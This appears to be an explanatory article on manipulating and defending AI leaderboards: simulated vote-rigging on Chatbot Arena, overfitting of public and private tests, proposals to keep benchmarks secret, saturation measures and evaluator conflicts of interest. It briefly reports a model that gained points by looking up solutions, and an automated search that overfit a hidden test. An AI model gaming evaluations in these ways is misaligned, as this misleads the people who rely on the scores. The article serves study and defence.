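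Image generators are recognisable as well. *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026) describes a method that recognises them from their pictures without any training.

Identifying a model is even easier for its own developer. Huang and colleagues point out that a company can record its model's replies and check whether a reply on the Arena is among them.

### How many votes it takes

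The researchers tested these attacks by adding simulated votes to the Arena's published records. Nobody has tested the attacks on the live ranking, and the Arena's operators told Huang and colleagues that they knew of no real attempt to manipulate it.

The attacker's main problem is that the site chooses the models at random. With 129 models, only about one match-up in 65 includes the target. An attacker who votes only when the target appears still has to go through all the other match-ups, so the number of match-ups matters more than the number of votes.

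| Simulation | Change in rank | Votes | Match-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Huang and colleagues | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| Cho and Kim | 5th to 1st | 3,066 | 22,200 |
| Cho and Kim | 5th to 2nd | 243 | 2,000 |

Huang and colleagues assumed that the classifier mistakes other models for the target 5% of the time. That rate should produce at least 10,000 mistaken votes over 206,000 match-ups, so their figure of 3,127 seems to include only the votes cast in match-ups that included the target.

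Cho and Kim's attacker needed far fewer match-ups partly because it also voted against the three top-ranked models. When it voted only for the target, reaching first place took 45,800 match-ups instead of 22,200. Cho and Kim also used about 140,000 past votes rather than 1.7 million, and a ranking based on fewer votes is easier to move. Better recognition helped less. With the simple word-count detector, the attacker also needed 22,200 match-ups to move the same model from fifth to first, although Cho and Kim's detector saved about a quarter of the match-ups for a model that started in 45th place.

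Min and colleagues found a way to use every match-up, even when the target isn't in it. The Arena calculates all the scores together, so each vote also affects models that weren't in the match-up. Suppose a rival ranks just above the target because it beat model X. A vote for some other model over X lowers X's score, so the rival's wins over X count for less and the rival's score drops slightly.

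With 20,000 extra votes and perfect knowledge of which models were being compared, this method raised targets by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 for voting only when the target appeared. Targets still rose 5 or 6 places when they never appeared. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models and an imperfect classifier, the average gain was 3 to 5 places.

### What the operators can do

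Huang and colleagues reported the weakness to the Arena in August 2024 and worked with its operators on defences. The site already had bot protection, limits on how often people could vote, and checks for suspicious users. The operators were also adding logins and CAPTCHAs.

Without such defences, the attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for training the classifier. Limits on each account raise the cost because the attacker needs more accounts. If each account were limited to 50 match-ups a day, 100 accounts would need 41 days to complete 206,000 match-ups.

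Checks for suspicious voting are easier to get around. A user who votes at random whenever the target is absent stands out, but can look normal by following the public ranking in those match-ups instead. The operators could publish a slightly altered ranking and watch for people who follow its errors, but this would mislead honest readers too. Min and colleagues found that mixing in about 20% normal votes cut the detection rate for one of their attacks to 20% and reduced the gain in rank by less than 15%. Discarding votes against strong favourites reduced the gain from about 10 places to 6 or 7.

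Huang and colleagues also suggest ignoring or giving less weight to votes on prompts that have been used before. Their attacker would then have to train a new classifier for every prompt, at about $2.20 each, or about $450,000 for 206,000 match-ups. But the detectors built by Min and colleagues and by Cho and Kim also work on prompts they weren't trained on, so an attacker using one would avoid most of this cost.

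## Whether private tests are gamed less in practice

Simulated voters could lift a model to first place on Chatbot Arena, but the operators told Huang and colleagues that they knew of no actual attempt to do this. On other benchmarks, entrants could also in theory inflate their scores a great deal by submitting repeatedly, but researchers who checked real leaderboards usually found much less inflation.

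### What years of reuse did to older tests

Kaggle contests provide the largest body of evidence. A team that overfits to the public test should score higher on it than on the final test. Roelofs and colleagues compared these scores across Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The larger gaps mostly appeared where the public test was very small, or where the public and final questions came from different sources.

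ImageNet was more exposed to gaming, since researchers had tuned classifiers to the same pictures for years and anyone could download the labels. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) retested existing models on new pictures collected by the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Each 1-point advantage on the old pictures corresponded, on average, to slightly more than 1 point on the new ones. If tuning to the test had produced the gains, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy. They lost slightly less than the others, so the new pictures were probably just harder.

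Memorising test questions that appear in training text can also inflate a language model's score. To measure this effect, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems designed to match GSM8K, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Chance does not explain a drop that large, since the difference between the two tests has a standard error of about 1.6 points for a model near 80% accuracy. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's exact text tended to drop further, as would be expected if they had memorised it. The leading models of the time dropped little or not at all.

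These results support hiding questions more than hiding scores. Exposure to published questions seems to have inflated some models' results, while years of tuning to reported scores did little measurable harm.

### Why tuning did less harm than theory allows

A majority vote over 1,000 random answer sheets would add about 10 points on a test of 10,000 yes/no questions. An ordinary team that makes 1,000 submissions gets as many scores but ignores most of the information in them, because it just tries a change, keeps it if the score rises, and otherwise reverts it.

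Suppose the team keeps no more than 10 of its 1,000 changes and uses the scores for nothing else. There are about 2.7 × 10²³ ways to choose which changes to keep, so there are at most that many possible final models. By the counting argument used earlier for leaderboards, the final score is then at most about 5 points too high, with 95% confidence. The corresponding limit for an entrant who makes full use of every exact score is 68 points, which is too large to be informative on a yes/no test.

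The models in a contest also tend to make the same mistakes. If two models are each right on 80% of 10,000 questions and their mistakes are unrelated, exactly one of them is right on 32% of the questions, and the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.57 percentage points from luck alone. If exactly one is right on only 4% of the questions, the standard deviation falls to 0.2 points, so choosing the top scorer selects much less for luck.

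Kaggle's separate final round also removes the reward for overfitting. On a permanent leaderboard, companies advertise the same score they can tune to, so the Kaggle results may understate how much overfitting occurs when a public score is worth money.

### When software does the tuning

The ARC Prize, a contest built on visual puzzles, came closer to the conditions theorists worry about. In *ARC Prize 2024: Technical Report*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) stated that the organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks over four contests, and warned that each score could reveal a little about the hidden tasks. Even if entrants had fixed every submission in advance, the standard bound for that many scores on 100 tasks allows errors of up to 25 points.

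That is a limit on what could have happened, and the organisers presented it as a risk, not a finding. Those 10,000 scores were spread across many teams, so no single entrant could combine them all. An ARC answer is a grid of coloured squares, and every square must be right, so an entrant can't recover it by trying a few options. The more realistic danger is that teams kept whichever program happened to suit those 100 tasks.

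Automated search increases that danger, but how much depends on what the search can do. If it only generates unrelated variants and keeps the best, the earlier formula for random yes/no guesses gives a gain of just 2.6 points after a million attempts on a 10,000-question test. The gain is much larger on short tests, reaching 26 points on a 100-question test with the same number of attempts.

A search that builds each attempt on earlier scores can do better. It can try thousands of small changes and keep any that raise the score, even those that make no sense. In the experiment by Ishida and colleagues, an automated search finished 6.5 points above the highest expected score achievable without gaming the test. On GSM8K's 1,319 questions, that gap is 4.7 standard errors.

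That was a deliberate demonstration, though, and the other recent cases involve different weaknesses. Poolside's model gained its points by looking up solutions, and Meta tested private variants on the Arena and chose which results to publish. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that an optimiser can overfit a hidden test, but not how much of any published score comes from overfitting. The reassuring results from Kaggle and ImageNet come from people tuning models by hand, and may not carry over to automated optimisers.

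### Hiding the questions and publishing the design

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose hiding a benchmark's *content* and publishing its *design*. The content consists of the questions, the answer key, the rule for marking an answer correct, and the formula that combines the marks into a score. The design is the account of what the benchmark measures and the evidence for that account.

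Truong and colleagues take the SAT, the American college admissions test, as their model. The College Board keeps the live questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Truong and colleagues add that AI tests need stricter secrecy than the SAT, because students forget most questions, while a company can log every question a test operator sends to its model.

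In one test cited as evidence of the problem, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy programming problems published before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. If the two sets were equally hard for the model, the chance of a split this extreme would be 1 in 184,756, so luck is not a plausible explanation even with only twenty problems.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) studies people who can spend resources to change how they look to a classifier. It shows that the most efficient classifier has to be partly random, where efficiency means accuracy minus the resources people spend on these changes.

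Randomness in the pass decision can discourage gaming. Suppose that passing a test is worth 10 to a company, and that each point gained by gaming costs 1. With a sharp pass mark of 70, a company with a score of 62 will spend 8 to pass. If the chance of passing instead rises by 5 percentage points with each point between 60 and 80, an extra point is worth only 0.5, which is less than it costs. The drawback is that a model that scores 75 without gaming fails a quarter of the time.

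Truong and colleagues compare this to a hidden test whose questions keep changing, so the same model may get a different score each time. With a fixed private test, by contrast, the company doesn't know the questions at first, but each reported score makes the next one more predictable. The theory therefore supports replacing questions, which is more demanding than hiding them. Braverman and Garg reject secrecy as a practical answer to manipulation because "some information is bound to leak over time".

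Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, consider hiding the weights on different skills. Suppose a company has 10 units of effort to divide between mathematics and coding, and each unit adds one point to that skill. If the company knows the weights are 80% for mathematics and 20% for coding, it will put everything into mathematics and score 8. If the operator secretly tosses a coin to decide which skill gets the 80%, putting everything into mathematics scores either 8 or 2, an average of 5. Dividing the effort equally always scores 5, so a company that dislikes risk will work on both skills.

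That result depends on Ederer and colleagues' assumption that the company dislikes risk. A company that needs a score of 7 to take first place, and gains nothing from second place, will prefer the gamble. AI companies that compete for the top of a leaderboard may be closer to this case.

### An index that became mostly private

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, ranks them by its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks. In September 2026, with version 4.2, it raised the weight on private, held-out tests from 20% to 40%, which it said would make it harder for laboratories to game the evaluations (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

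Version 5 followed on 27 October. A notice on Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) calls it the first version with most of its weight on private datasets, but doesn't give a percentage. A Chinese technology site's report, IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, puts the private share at 60%, counting tests where only the answers are hidden. The weights in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* fit that figure:

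| Test | Weight in version 5 | Questions or answers held back |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 15% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 15% | Yes |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | 15% | Yes |
| CritPt v2 (physics research) | 10% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA (office software) | 5% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific computing) | 15% | No |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 10% | No |
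| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% | No |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 5% | No |

In July, version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis (2026) index placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 third overall, behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models. In version 4.2, released seven weeks later, Meta and SpaceXAI had overtaken Moonshot, which fell to fifth among the laboratories. But Meta had moved from Muse Spark 1.1 to 1.3 in the meantime. The newly added tests carried 25% of the weight, and 10 of those 25 percentage points went to GDP.pdf, which is public.

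Version 5 had a larger effect on models with downloadable weights. IT之家 reports that the best of them trailed the leader by 3 points under version 4.3 and by 12 under version 5, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. Moonshot had announced Kimi's weights but not yet released them, and the best model with released weights scored 32. The article concludes that private questions had removed points that companies had gained by optimising for public ones.

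The article's own figures make that explanation doubtful. It says the most glaring gaps are on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which are both public. On HLE-Diamond, Opus 5.5 scored 68% and Kimi 37%. At a weight of 10%, that difference accounts for 3.1 of the 12 points. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Kimi scored 34% and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 63%. If Opus 5.5 scored between those two, the test accounts for at most another 4.4 points. On the private FrontierCode test, DeepSeek's downloadable V4.1 Flash scored 28%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%.

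Version 5 also gave more weight to long tasks that require tools, and no test from the January version remained in its original form. FrontierCode gives a zero to any code change that fails one essential check, even if the code runs. A model might fall in the ranking because it had memorised the old questions, or because it is worse at the new kind of work.

Telling these explanations apart requires public and private questions of the same kind, as with GSM8K and GSM1k. AutomationBench might allow this comparison because it has a public repository and a private set of 657 tasks. If one company's models did much better on the public tasks than on the private ones, and other companies' models didn't, that would be good evidence of overfitting. A change in rank after the whole index is rebuilt is weak evidence of overfitting.

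### Private benchmarks also stop separating models

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied how benchmarks lose their ability to distinguish the best models, which they call *saturation*. They collected 60 text benchmarks, mostly from AI companies' own evaluation reports and from widely cited papers. They then compared the score of the top model on each, s₁, with that of the fifth, s₅:

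R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, saturation index = exp(−R²).

SE is the estimated standard error of the difference. An index near 1 means the top five are too close to tell apart, and an index near 0 means they are clearly separated. The index was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and advise operators not to rely on private test sets alone to keep a benchmark useful. The strongest predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and having few questions, although the simple trend with age was not statistically significant.

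However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from 7% to 93%. The study provides no evidence that secrecy delays saturation, but it included too few private benchmarks to detect even a large delay.

The index also depends heavily on an unusual standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate it as if a test with n questions had only √n. Suppose the top model scores 90% on 10,000 questions and the fifth scores 86%. Their index is 0.47, which they class as moderate saturation. With an ordinary standard error, the two scores are almost nine standard errors apart and the index is practically zero. Switching to the ordinary formula kept the benchmarks in a similar order, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation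 category.

Even a perfect measure of saturation would not measure gaming. A benchmark will saturate without any cheating if every leading model can do the task, and Akhtar and colleagues say that this can be a sign of progress. Cheating can also make a benchmark look less saturated. If the top five models all score 80% on a 10,000-question test, the index is 1. If one of them then memorises enough answers to score 95%, the index falls almost to zero.

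### Who finds the flaws in a closed system

Keeping a benchmark private may also make it harder to get its mistakes fixed. Park and Park model this problem for software. Hackers choose which system to examine, and the first to find a flaw wins. Honest hackers report the flaw so the owner can repair it, and malicious ones exploit it. Hackers can examine an open system for free but incur a cost to examine a closed one.

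Suppose a flaw is worth 10 to a criminal and 3 to an honest researcher, and each has an even chance of finding it first. If examining a closed system costs 2, the criminal expects to gain 5 − 2 = 3, while the researcher expects to lose 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Only the criminal will look, because secrecy deters the people with the least to gain, who tend to be honest.

Park and Park prove that honest hackers are more likely to find a flaw first in an open system than in a closed one, and that malicious hackers are less likely to. The result assumes that malicious hackers tend to gain more from a flaw than honest ones, that both are equally skilled, and that closed systems can be penetrated. It also assumes that at least some honest hackers can examine open systems at no cost.

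The main result also depends on having enough hackers, since a closed system that nobody examines is safe. But the number can be small. If hackers choose systems independently and a system attracts five on average, the chance that it attracts none is under 1%.

The argument does not apply to a benchmark's questions. When an honest researcher reports a software flaw, the owner fixes it and the system becomes safer, but when someone reports finding a benchmark's answer key, the operator has to write new questions. Publishing the questions would itself leak them, so it would not attract helpful inspection of a hidden weakness.

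It applies much better to flaws in how a benchmark is built, such as a grader that accepts empty replies, a wrong answer in the key or a copy of the solution left in the agent's files. An operator can fix these once somebody reports them. Such flaws are common. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied, and outsiders can document problems more easily in a benchmark they can inspect. The rewards may also be as unequal as in the model, since a company can use an inflated score to attract publicity and investment, while an independent checker might get only a paper.

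Park and Park therefore partly disagree with Truong and colleagues, who say the marking rule and scoring formula should be hidden. The best compromise is probably to publish the grading code and the formula but keep the questions and answers secret. Companies could then optimise for the known weights, as Ederer and colleagues would predict, but outsiders could find broken graders. The hidden answer key could still contain mistakes, so the operator would need to pay somebody independent to check it.

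### Evaluators with customers

Outsiders who can't see the questions have to trust whoever chose them. Bansal and Maini (2025) point out in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that some private evaluators have a financial reason to favour certain models. Scale AI runs a private leaderboard called SEAL and also sells training data to AI companies, and its website listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while it was ranking their models. Such an evaluator could write questions that suit its customers' models without anyone outside being able to check.

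Bansal and Maini also describe a bias that can arise without dishonesty. If the same people write a customer's training data and later judge its model's answers, they may prefer answers that resemble their own. Bansal and Maini simulated this with two language models of similar rank, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, standing in for the staff of two companies. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one copy of a smaller model on each set of answers, then had both judges compare the two copies on 805 new requests.

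| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o | Preferred the copy trained on Claude |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

Changing the judge moved each copy's rating by 44 points on a scale like Chatbot Arena's. Companies have boasted about leads of 5 to 20 points. The judges clearly disagree, but the experiment can't show how biased each was. GPT-4o's near-even split could mean that it was neutral and Claude favoured its own style, or that Claude's copy was better and GPT-4o marked it down.

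Human judges might also behave differently from language models. Bansal and Maini say they saw no such effect in the SEAL rankings at the time. The problem matters most for tests like AA-Briefcase, where judges decide which of two reports is better, and hardly arises for questions with a single correct answer.

Artificial Analysis tries to limit this bias in AA-Briefcase by randomly picking a judge model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google each time it compares two reports. This dilutes any favour a judge shows to its own family. However, companies with no model on the panel, such as Meta or Moonshot, never benefit from that favour, while each of the three can benefit about a third of the time.

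Bansal and Maini want evaluators to publish their financial ties to the companies they rank, and to separate the staff who write training data from those who run the tests, as banks must separate departments with conflicting interests. Truong and colleagues cite NIST, the US standards agency, as an example of an evaluator without commercial interests. NIST has tested face-recognition systems on secret pictures since the 2000s, and often keeps the pictures secret after a test ends. Its reports include breakdowns of errors as well as rankings, so buyers can see where a system fails without seeing the pictures.
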